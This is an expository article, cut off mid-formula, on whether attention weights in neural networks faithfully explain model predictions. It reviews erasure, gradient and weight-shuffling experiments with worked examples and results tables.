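# Whether attention weights explain a model's predictions

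## What attention weights are, and what would make them an explanation

An attention mechanism is a component of a neural network that gives each part of an input a number and passes on an average in which the parts with larger numbers count for more. These numbers, called attention weights, are never negative and sum to 1 within one attention step, so they form a distribution over the input, called the attention distribution. Because each weight belongs to something a person can read, such as a word or a sentence, people often treat the weights as the reasons for the output. For example, if a model labels a film review negative and most of the weight is on "dreadful", they would conclude that the model chose the label because of that word. Researchers have disputed this inference since 2019.

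Attention comes from machine translation. In 2014, most neural translation systems encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers) and generated the translation from that vector alone, which worked badly for long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) let the system use information from every source position to produce each output word. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this change raised the English-to-French score from 17.82 to 26.75 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

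### One attention step, in order

An encoder, the part of the network that reads the input, computes a vector $h_j$ for each position $j$. These vectors are the encoder states. The network also holds a query $q$, a vector that represents what it needs at that moment. In translation the query is the current state of the decoder, the part that writes the output; in question answering it is the encoded question. A scoring function compares the query with each encoder state and returns a score $e_j$, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

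$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

The context vector, $c = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j$, is the weighted average of the encoder states, and the network uses it to make a prediction. A yes-or-no classifier computes $\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot c)$, where $\theta$ is a vector of learned parameters and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability. A translation system also uses the decoder state and the previous output word, then repeats the step with new weights for the next word.

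Two scoring functions are common. Bahdanau and colleagues used additive scoring, a small neural network with learned parameters $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$:

$$e_j = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_j + W_2 q)$$

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, used the scaled dot product, where $m$ is the length of the vectors:

$$e_j = \frac{h_j \cdot q}{\sqrt{m}}$$

*Attention Is All You Need* divides the dot product by $\sqrt{m}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores may push the softmax into a region where the gradients that drive training become extremely small. With either scoring function, training doesn't specify which words matter. It adjusts the function along with the rest of the network to make the final output more accurate.

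For example, a classifier might read the three-word review "a lavish bore" and estimate the probability that it is positive. The "contribution" of an encoder state $h_j$ here means $\theta \cdot h_j$, the amount the state would add to the final score if its attention weight were 1.

| Word | Score $e_j$ | Weight $\alpha_j$ | Contribution | Weight × contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
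| lavish | 0.69 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| bore | 1.95 | 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 |

The last column sums to −1.3, and $\sigma(-1.3)$ is 0.21, so the classifier leans clearly towards "negative". As the weights suggest, "bore" contributed most to this result. But each product depends on both the word's weight and its state's contribution, and a heat map shades words by weight alone. If the state for "bore" had contributed 0 instead of −2, its weight of 0.7 would have looked the same on the heat map, but the probability would have been 0.52.

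### What an encoder state contains

The toy example also simplifies by treating each encoder state as if it belonged to one word. Most of the experiments from 2017 to 2020 use recurrent encoders, which read the words in order and update a running state at each one, so every state also depends on the earlier words. Bahdanau and colleagues ran one such network forwards and another backwards and joined the two states at each position. The joined state describes the whole sentence, with a strong emphasis on the words around position $j$. The later experiments usually use an LSTM (long short-term memory), called a BiLSTM when it runs in both directions. In a BiLSTM, a weight of 0.7 at "bore" applies to a vector that also depends on "a" and "lavish". For contrast, Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, also tested an encoder that transforms each word separately, so a weight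 on a state is a weight on the word.

The transformer, the architecture that Vaswani and colleagues introduced and that today's language models use, drops recurrence. Its positions weight one another, an arrangement called self-attention. Each position supplies a query, a key for queries to score against, and a value vector, which the attention weight multiplies:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

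Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, and the layers are stacked. The original model had 8 heads in each of 6 encoder layers, so the encoder alone computes 48 attention distributions for every input position. Above the first layer, each value vector mixes information from many positions. A residual connection also adds each layer's input to its output, so information can reach higher layers without passing through any attention weight. A word's attention weight in a transformer is therefore well defined only for a particular layer, head and query position.

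### Why people read the weights as reasons

Attention weights have been read as explanations since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted their weights as a grid of French words against English ones and said the grid shows which source positions mattered more in generating each target word. The plots are persuasive. To write "zone économique européenne", the system put its weight first on "Area", skipping "European" and "Economic", and then moved back through those two words one at a time, as a bilingual reader would. Two years later Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, wrote that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace quote that sentence as a summary of what the field believed, but they omit its second half, where Li and colleagues limit the claim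 by saying it holds "at least" for tasks such as translation and summarization, in which the model aligns outputs with inputs. Sentiment classification has no such alignment because it assigns one label to a whole text.

The practice continues outside translation. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, built a system that reads the description of a court case and predicts which statutes apply. It turns each sentence into a vector, then computes separate attention weights over the sentences for each statute, using a query derived from the statute's text. When it predicts a statute, it shows the user the sentence with the highest weight in each of its three heads. For Section 498A of the Indian Penal Code, which punishes cruelty to a wife by her husband or his relatives, it picked out a sentence about a man who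 harassed his wife over her dowry. In medicine, *An Asynchronous Federated Learning Platform for Lung Adenocarcinoma Grading* (2026) presents heat maps of attention over tissue slides as the basis on which a model separates high-risk from low-risk tumours.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Such uses conflate what the model weighted, what changed its output, and what a person finds convincing, which is a fact about people rather than the model. Nobody disputes that the attention distribution shows what the model weighted. Finding out what changed the output requires intervening, which means removing or altering a part and running the model again. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) states that inspecting weights without intervening cannot establish causes.

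An attention map can look plausible even when the inputs it weights have little effect on the prediction. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a model that grades pain in sheep's faces and attends to clinical descriptors for each region of the face. Its attention map was orderly and looked like clinical reasoning, but removing a whole descriptor changed the predicted class's score by only about 0.0001, when scores range from about 1 to 10.

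Pawar and colleagues did intervene, with mixed results. When they deleted the sentences highlighted for a predicted statute, the system dropped 43% of its 59,087 predictions on the Indian data but only 12% of its 1,657 predictions on data from the European Court of Human Rights. When they fed in only the highlighted sentences, it kept its prediction 71% of the time on the Indian data and 90% on the European data. So the highlighted sentences were usually enough, but more often than not the system could do without them. Pawar and colleagues suggest that fewer European predictions were dropped because those case files are long and repetitive, which is reasonable. However, they give no figures for sentences picked at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the 90% is due to the weights.

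Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be either one without the other. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction.

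An explanation can help people make better decisions even if it doesn't reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlighting had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Similarly, Pawar and colleagues hope that lawyers will discard predictions whose explanations make no sense, but this filter might work well even with unfaithful explanations.

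Whether attention explains a prediction depends on which kind of explanation is wanted, as *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) argues. If the explanation only has to be plausible, we can test it by asking people whether they find it convincing, and it doesn't matter that other weights could have supported a different explanation. That may be enough for a lawyer who only wants to find the relevant passage quickly. Someone checking whether the system relied on a defendant's ethnicity needs a faithful explanation, one that reflects how the system actually made its prediction, and a convincing but unfaithful one would do harm.

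Faithfulness is also the harder of the two to test, because there is no record of a model's "reasoning" to compare the explanation with. Researchers use proxies instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. One practical criterion is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. It comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns the explanations that language models write for their own answers, but it also applies to heat maps. If "bore" determined the model's prediction for the review, then changing it to "treat" should change the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model will fail on some input, so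 a single counterexample proves little about whether the method is useful.

### Measuring importance and change

Gradient importance, one of four measures that recur in the experiments, is how much the output changes when one input word changes very slightly, calculated as a derivative. Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed when they compute it, so it shows how sensitive the output is to a word given the weights shown in the heat map.

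Leave-one-out importance is a cruder measure of how far the output moves when a word is deleted and the whole model is run again. It is one kind of erasure test, and the result can depend on where the erasure happens. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) leave the input alone, set the chosen attention weights to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1, which isolates the attention layer from the encoder beneath it. In the toy review, erasing "bore" this way leaves weights of 1/3 and 2/3 on the other two words and raises the positive probability from 0.21 to 0.58, while erasing "a" lowers it only to 0.19. Deleting "bore" from the input of a BiLSTM would also change the remaining encoder states, so the two tests could disagree. They give the same result in the statute system because it encodes each sentence separately.

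Neither gradient nor leave-one-out importance is a ground truth, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful" and either would be enough for a negative prediction, deleting one barely changes the prediction, so both words get low leave-one-out scores.

Total variation distance (TVD) measures how far an output has moved. For two output distributions over the possible labels,

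$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1,\hat{y}_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i}-\hat{y}_{2i}|$$

With two labels, the TVD is the difference between the two probabilities of the positive label, so erasing "bore" gives 0.37 and erasing "a" gives 0.02.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two attention distributions are. It compares each with their average $\bar{\alpha}$:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1,\alpha_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(\alpha_1\,\|\,\bar{\alpha}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(\alpha_2\,\|\,\bar{\alpha}), \qquad \text{KL}(a\,\|\,b)=\sum_i a_i \ln\frac{a_i}{b_i}$$

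JSD is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when no position gets weight from both. Swapping the weights of "a" and "bore" in the toy review gives a JSD of 0.25 and moves the probability to 0.48, a TVD of 0.26. In this small model, a moderate change in the weights produces a considerable change in the output. A large JSD with a TVD near 0 would mean that very different heat maps go with nearly the same prediction.

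### The dispute

Jain and Wallace judge attention by its faithfulness. They argue that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that an explanation need not be the only one possible, and that the weights cannot fairly be changed in isolation because the rest of the model was trained together with them. A separate line of work, closer to attention's origins in translation, treats it as a stand-in for a hidden alignment between input and output. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) surveyed the debate in *Is Attention Explanation?* and found that researchers from different areas were contributing to it without citing one another. In *Interpreting what Attention Mechanisms "Know" in Language Models*, Vidhanaarachchi, Nugaliyadde and colleagues (2026) reviewed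 191 studies published between 2016 and 2025 and still describe conflicting views on whether the weights give faithful interpretations.

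## Whether high weights mark the inputs that matter

A heat map shades each word by its attention weight, but in a recurrent model the weight applies to a state that also depends on other words. In "not good", the forward network processes "not" before "good", so the state at "good" can represent the whole phrase. If that state gets most of the weight in a review that the model labels negative, the heat map shades "good", and a reader may wrongly conclude that the model misread the review.

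High attention weights could mark the hidden states that drive a prediction without marking the words that drive it. In 2019, Jain and Wallace compared the weights with the importance of words, and Serrano and Smith's *Is Attention Interpretable?* compared them with the importance of hidden states.

### Weights compared with the importance of words

Jain and Wallace trained BiLSTM models with attention on twelve tasks. Seven were yes-or-no classification of texts such as film reviews, tweets about drug side effects and hospital discharge summaries. Four were question answering, one on CNN news articles and three on bAbI, a set of short artificial stories. In the twelfth, SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

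For every word in every test text, they computed the attention weight, the gradient importance and the leave-one-out importance, measured as a TVD. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Without ties, a τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

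The table gives mean correlations for some of the tasks, with a range where the mean differs between classes.

| Task | Gradients, recurrent encoder | Gradients, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
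| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

Across the twelve tasks, the mean correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for recurrent encoders and from 0.48 to 0.84 for averaging encoders, which transform each word separately. The correlations in the hospital records were almost always statistically significant, but those records average about 2,000 words, and even a weak correlation is significant in a text that long.

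Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the trouble, because it mixes the words before attention weights them. The formula for the gradient supports this. In a yes-or-no classifier with the attention weights held fixed, as in this experiment, the gradient importance of word $j$ under an averaging encoder is

$$g_j = \hat{y}(1-\hat{y})\;\alpha_j\left|\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

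where $x_j$ is the input value for the word. The word affects only its own state, so its weight $\alpha_j$ multiplies the whole expression. In a BiLSTM the word affects every state:

$$g_j = \hat{y}(1-\hat{y})\left|\sum_k \alpha_k\,\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

A word with almost no attention weight can have a large gradient because it changes the state of a neighbouring word that has a large weight, as "not" does to "good" in "not good".

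Some of the agreement under averaging encoders is also automatic, because the weight is a factor in the formula for the gradient. Leave-one-out scores are a fairer comparison because the model recomputes its weights after each deletion. The gap is similar with these scores, with the correlation about 0.375 higher on average for averaging encoders than for recurrent ones. Averaging encoders were also much worse at question answering, so the 0.84 in the table comes from a model that does its task badly. The comparison is more informative on the classification tasks, where averaging encoders did about as well as the BiLSTM.

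### Noise and the lack of a ground truth

Most words in a long text hardly affect the prediction, so their relative order is close to arbitrary. Kendall's τ counts a disagreement about the order of two such words as heavily as one about the two most important words. Attention weights and gradients could therefore rank the most important words the same way and still have a low τ.

Jain and Wallace accept that this noise may lower their figures, but they doubt that it accounts for them. The noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet those two measures agree with each other better than attention agrees with either. The average difference is more than 0.2, except on SNLI. Noise alone would not explain the advantage of averaging encoders either. Still, they acknowledge that attention may agree with the other measures on the top few words.

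Later evidence makes that possibility more likely for some tasks. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) considered τ misleading because of the noise among low-ranked words, so they used Pearson's correlation instead. It compares the sizes of the values, so a few large ones can dominate it. For ordinary LSTM models, they found a mean correlation with gradients of 0.72 on the hockey and baseball posts and 0.80 on the IMDB reviews. They trained their own models, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the 0.08 to 0.13 and 0.37 in the table. But the difference is large enough to suggest that much of the disagreement on these tasks concerns words that a heat map would barely shade. The Pearson correlation was much lower on some other tasks. It was 0.16 on the bAbI task with two supporting facts and 0.19 on pairs of Quora questions,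 where the model judges whether the two mean the same.

The other objection is that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are a ground truth, so when they disagree with attention, they might be wrong. Jain and Wallace reply that poor agreement with more than one measure should still give users pause, though they concede that how strong the correlation ought to be is subjective. The reply is fair, but both measures score words, while attention assigns weights to the encoder's states. A low correlation could therefore mean only that the encoder moved information from one word's position to another before attention was applied.

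### Erasing the weights themselves

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith avoided this problem by erasing attention weights instead of words, which leaves the encoder unchanged. This is a lower standard than Jain and Wallace's because the weights have to identify only the important states, not the important words, so passing would not justify a heat map over words. Failing would be more serious than a poor correlation with word importance, because the encoder's mixing could not explain it.

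The effect of one erasure has a simple form when the last layer is linear, as it is in these models. Let $s = \theta \cdot c$ be the score of a yes-or-no classifier. Erasing state $j$ and rescaling the other weights changes the score by

$$s' - s = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,\bigl(s - \theta\cdot h_j\bigr)$$

The effect of removing a state depends on both its weight and the gap between its own contribution, $\theta \cdot h_j$, and the score that all the states produce together. If the state's contribution equals that score, removing it has no effect, even if its weight is large.

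Serrano and Smith used four datasets. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some models were hierarchical attention networks, which combine words into sentence vectors and then attend over the sentences. Others attended directly over all the words. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer of each model.

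The first test compared the item with the highest weight against another item picked at random. Removing the top item nearly always changed the output distribution more than removing the random one, and the exceptions mostly involved two items with similar weights. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the top item's weight was higher by 0.4.

Serrano and Smith also recorded whether each removal changed the predicted label, which they call a decision flip. These are the percentages of test texts for the hierarchical networks with recurrent encoders, from *Is Attention Interpretable?*:

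| Dataset | Only the top sentence flips the label | Only the random sentence does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

When only one of the two removals flipped the label, it was usually the removal of the top sentence. This was about three times as common as the reverse on Amazon and nearly nine times as common on IMDB, so the weights do carry information about importance. But removing the top sentence flipped the label in only 9% to 14% of texts (the "only the top sentence" and "both" columns combined). One might expect it to matter more often, since the texts average only 4 to 16 sentences.

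Redundancy probably explains part of this, and it also lowers leave-one-out scores. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. In the formula, each of these sentences contributes about as much as the average, so removing one barely changes the score, whatever its weight.

### Removing items in ranked order

To deal with redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed items one at a time, from the top of a ranking down, until the label flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. The ideal comparison would be the smallest set of items whose removal flips the label, but finding it means trying every subset, which takes far too long. Instead, they compared the ranking by attention weight with three others: random order, order by gradient, and order by gradient multiplied by attention weight. The gradient here is the derivative of the winning label's probability with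 respect to each attention weight, whereas Jain and Wallace used gradients with respect to the input words.

Removing inputs in order of attention weight usually flipped the label sooner than removing them in random order. Ranking them by gradient often required even fewer removals, although the gradient ranking ignores how large the weights are. In ten of the sixteen models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking on more than half of the test texts. In all sixteen, it needed fewer at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the weight usually reduced the number of removals a little further.

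An attention weight has no sign, so it doesn't show which label an input favours. Suppose a classifier reads three sentences with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and contributions 0.2, −2 and 1. The score is −0.3, so it predicts "negative". Erasing the sentence with weight 0.5 and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 lowers the score to −0.8, because that sentence leaned slightly towards "positive". Erasing sentences in order of weight, highest first, takes two removals to flip the label. The derivative of the score with respect to a weight is that sentence's contribution, so the gradient ranking starts with the sentence that contributes −2. Erasing that sentence alone raises the score to 0.43 and flips the label.

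Ranking by gradient alone also has a weakness, since a state can have a large gradient but almost no weight, so that removing it changes little. The appendix to *Is Attention Interpretable?* reports results consistent with this. In 14 of 24 models, removing only the top item by gradient flipped the label less often than removing only the top item by attention. The gradient ranking's advantage came from texts that needed several removals. Ranking by the product of gradient and weight beat ranking by attention in all 24 models, even on single removals.

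Many texts kept their label after a surprising number of weights were removed, whichever ranking was used. For several combinations of model and ranking, at least half of the texts kept their label until nearly all the weights were gone. In models that attend over hundreds of words, most weights are tiny, and changing the label often meant removing many of the tiny ones too. A heat map that highlights five words would mislead a reader about such a model even if those five had the largest individual effects.

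The encoder made a large difference here as well. Labels flipped much sooner when a convolutional encoder replaced the recurrent one, so that each state contained only a word and its two neighbours on either side. They flipped sooner again in models with no encoder, where attention weights were about as good a guide as gradients, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few informative words across many states. This doesn't account for all of the change, because random removals also flipped labels sooner in the models without an encoder, which suggests that their decisions were less stable. The models without an encoder were also less accurate, by 3 to 6 percentage points for those that attend over words.

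### When the encoder states resemble each other

Spreading evidence across states should also make the states more alike. Mohankumar and colleagues argue that this similarity is why the weights matter so little in LSTM models. If the states are nearly the same, almost any set of weights produces nearly the same context vector.

In a variant of the toy review, the three states have contributions of −1.2, −1.3 and −1.4, and the weights are still 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The probability of a positive label is 0.204. Reversing the weights to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 raises it only to 0.224, even though the heat map now shades a different word most heavily. In the original review, the same reversal raised the probability from 0.21 to 0.48.

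Mohankumar and colleagues measured the similarity of the states by their conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states in the text:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \cos(h_j, \bar{h}), \qquad \bar{h} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j$$

A conicity of 1 means that all the states point in the same direction. Across 14 tasks, ordinary LSTMs had a conicity between 0.43 and 0.77, while vectors pointing in random directions would have had between 0.02 and 0.30. The paper describes the states as lying in a narrow cone, which seems too strong for the lower end of the LSTMs' range. A cosine of 0.77 corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees, but 0.43 corresponds to about 65. Moreover, the prediction depends on the contributions $\theta \cdot h_j$, which can differ even between states that point in similar directions.

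Better evidence comes from changing the similarity and observing the effect on the weights, which Mohankumar and colleagues did in two ways. Their Orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new state its component along the mean of the earlier states. Their Diversity LSTM keeps the usual architecture but adds a penalty for high conicity to the training objective, so training balances task accuracy against keeping the states apart. The table compares ordinary and Diversity LSTMs, and its last column gives the mean Pearson correlation between weights and gradients.

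| Task | Accuracy (%) | Conicity | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 89.5 → 88.5 | 0.69 → 0.08 | 0.80 → 0.89 |
| Yelp | 95.6 → 95.4 | 0.53 → 0.06 | 0.55 → 0.79 |
| Quora question pairs | 78.7 → 78.4 | 0.59 → 0.04 | 0.19 → 0.58 |
| SNLI | 78.2 → 77.0 | 0.56 → 0.12 | 0.58 → 0.51 |
| CNN questions | 63.1 → 58.2 | 0.45 → 0.06 | 0.58 → 0.75 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 40.1 → 40.2 | 0.48 → 0.05 | 0.16 → 0.70 |

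The correlation rose on every task except SNLI, usually with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was the CNN questions, where accuracy fell by about 5 points with the Diversity LSTM and about 9 with the Orthogonal LSTM. Removing states in order of attention also flipped the label much sooner in the new models on several datasets, and shuffling the weights changed the output more.

In question answering, by contrast, the ordinary LSTM's predictions already flipped quickly as states were removed. Its largest attention weights tended to fall on the answer itself, and the model could not give the answer once that state was gone. Yet Jain and Wallace found correlations of only 0.17 to 0.30 between attention weights and gradients on question answering. Evidently, the top weight can matter a great deal even when the correlation over all the words is low.

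The ordinary models also gave punctuation 28.6% of their attention on Yelp, where it made up only 11.0% of the text, and 34.0% on Amazon, where it made up 10.5%. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the states at these positions summarise the context instead of representing the punctuation mark. In the Diversity LSTM, punctuation's share fell to 3.1% on Yelp and 13.8% on Amazon, and more of the weight went to adjectives. Transformers also put weight on punctuation, partly for other reasons.

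Fifteen computer science graduates compared the two models' heat maps on 200 examples from each of four datasets, with three graduates judging each example. They chose the Diversity LSTM's heat map as the better explanation in 62% of cases on SNLI, 72% on Yelp, 88% on the Quora pairs and 99% on the simplest bAbI task. These preferences are evidence of plausibility, while the evidence for faithfulness is the quicker flips and the higher correlations.

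These methods produce a new model whose weights are easier to trust, but they can't repair the explanations of a model already in use. A developer who is free to choose a model could also use a simpler network that has attention but no recurrence. Mohankumar and colleagues trained one for comparison, and it reached 88.3% on IMDB, almost the same as the Diversity LSTM. It did worse on Amazon, at 87.9% against 92.9%, and much worse on the simplest bAbI task, at 42% against 100%. So keeping a recurrent encoder and separating its states is most worthwhile when the task depends on how words combine.

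### Inputs the model never met in training

One objection to all these removal tests is that they put the model in a situation it wasn't trained for. If a sentence classifier has seen only complete sentences, its response to one with a missing word may reflect how it handles strange inputs more than how it uses that word.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this concern into their definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions. "Agreement" requires the explanation to predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the model. "Validity" requires that training prepared the model for that kind of intervention. They argue that common ways of removing a word, such as replacing it with zeros or a random token, fail validity. Gradients can fail agreement because they measure the effect of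 a tiny change, which may be quite different from the effect of removing a word.

The 2019 experiments are less valid the further they take the model from what it saw in training. Deleting one word from a long review, as Jain and Wallace did, leaves something close to an ordinary review, but deleting "not" from a five-word sentence may not. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights after each removal because the context vector would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training. Their single removals are therefore fairly safe, but their long sequences of removals are less so, since after hundreds of them the context vector is an average of states that the model had almost ignored. If the label was still unchanged after the last removal, they replaced the context vector with zeros, which is clearly unlike anything in training. The very late label changes are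 therefore the weakest part of their evidence.

The comparison between rankings is more reliable because every ranking was tested with the same kind of removal. It could still be skewed, though, because removing states by gradient ranking takes out those that support the decision, and the unusually one-sided set that remains might be unfamiliar to the classifier.

Agreement is a harder condition for attention weights to meet. Erasing the state with weight 0.7 changes the probability by 0.37 in the original toy review, but by less than 0.02 in the version with similar states. The weight alone is therefore not enough to predict the effect of erasing the state, even if the erasure is perfectly valid.

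Madsen and colleagues propose making removal tests more trustworthy through training. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by restoring words that were replaced with a mask symbol. Because it has seen many texts with words missing, masking a word gives a fair measure of that word's effect. However, the resulting explanation is based on the measured effect of masking and doesn't use the attention weights.

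### Removal tests that attention has passed

Attention weights did well in a recent test on medical data. In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) built a model that forecasts measurements such as blood pressure and creatinine from irregular hospital records. For each forecast, the model weights the recent values and trends of all the variables. Setting the three largest weights to zero and rescaling the others raised the mean squared error, initially about 0.002, by 0.0417. Doing the same with the three smallest weights changed it by about −0.00001. They conclude from this that the weights are faithful.

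The result is consistent with the earlier findings about encoders. In this model, each value vector comes from a single variable, and the variables aren't mixed before attention weights them. So a weight labelled "creatinine" applies to creatinine, much as a weight in an averaging encoder applies to one word.

But the test is easy to pass. A state with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the weighted average, so erasing the three smallest of 37 weights would do little in nearly any attention model. A more informative test would compare the top three with three variables picked at random, or with the top three in a gradient ranking, as Serrano and Smith did. Joshi and Hauskrecht report neither comparison, and they ran the test on only one dataset. They also measured the average error instead of the change in the forecasts, and the average error can stay the same while some forecasts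 improve and others get worse. Validity is also a concern, but it would be easy to address. Hospital records have many gaps, so the model already has a way to represent an unmeasured variable, and the test could have used it.

The weights also leave out a large part of each forecast, because the model starts from the last observed value and uses attention to compute a correction to it. In one example, a patient's last lactate measurement was 16.96 and the model predicted 21.33, so attention produced only the 4.37 difference. The largest weight fell on bicarbonate, but treating bicarbonate as the most important input would overlook the earlier lactate reading, which supplied most of the predicted value without passing through any attention weight.

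Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, also report more faithful "attention" in image classifiers, but they use the term for a heat map rather than attention weights. The heat map comes from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate which regions of an image support a class and works on networks that have no attention mechanism. They trained classifiers to keep this heat map inside the outline of the object, then blacked out pixels, hottest first, and tracked the classifier's confidence. The area under the confidence curve was 39% lower than for classifiers trained with rougher outlines, which means that confidence fell faster. When they started from a black image and restored pixels in the same order, the area was 35.3% higher.

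These figures show that training can bring a gradient heat map closer to what a classifier uses, but they are not evidence about attention weights. The test also compares classifiers that were trained differently, and they may respond differently to blacked-out pixels, which are a standard example of an unfamiliar input. The new classifier's confidence might fall faster because its heat map is more accurate, or because the classifier handles damaged images less well.

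## Whether different weights would give the same prediction

Jain and Wallace changed a model's attention weights, left the rest of the model alone, and checked whether its prediction stayed the same. The model gave one film review a 0.01 probability of being positive. A heat map of the original weights shaded "waste", so a reader would probably conclude that the model labeled the review negative because it attended to that word. Jain and Wallace found other weights that concentrated on "was" and still produced 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so the original heat map is misleading.

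Their general argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the attention weights were the reason for a prediction, very different weights would have produced a different prediction.
2. Very different weights often produce almost the same prediction.
3. So the attention weights are often not the reason for the prediction.

The first premise requires an explanation to be exclusive, meaning that no very different explanation fits the same prediction. The second premise is a claim about how models behave, and Jain and Wallace ran two experiments to support it. Both experiments keep the encoder states fixed, replace the original attention weights with new ones, and use the output layer to compute a new prediction.

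### Shuffled weights

In the first experiment, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the weights of each test text 100 times and took the median change in the prediction, measured by TVD. In a long text, a shuffle nearly always moves the largest weight to a different word. The median change for the "waste" review was only 0.006.

Shuffling the weights barely changed the prediction for many texts where one word had most of the weight, although these are the texts where shuffling should have the largest effect if the weights mattered. Bibal and colleagues report that Mohankumar and colleagues later repeated the test on ordinary LSTM models and also found little change.

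Shuffling the weights did change the prediction a great deal when the model predicted from a hospital record that a patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest that this is because a few words indicate diabetes very reliably, and the probability drops once the model stops attending to them. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out another exception in Jain and Wallace's plots, the questions about CNN articles, where random shuffles also changed the output considerably. That task has many possible answers, while most of the others have only two or three.

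### The search for the most different weights

Shuffling shows what typically happens when the weights change. The second experiment looks for the most extreme case, a set of weights as different as possible from the original that leaves the prediction almost unchanged. Jain and Wallace call these adversarial weights. For each text, they searched for $k$ sets at once, $\alpha^{(1)},\dots,\alpha^{(k)}$, that maximise

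$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)},\hat{\alpha}) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)},\alpha^{(j)})$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \text{TVD}\bigl(\hat{y}(\alpha^{(i)}),\hat{y}(\hat{\alpha})\bigr)\le\epsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

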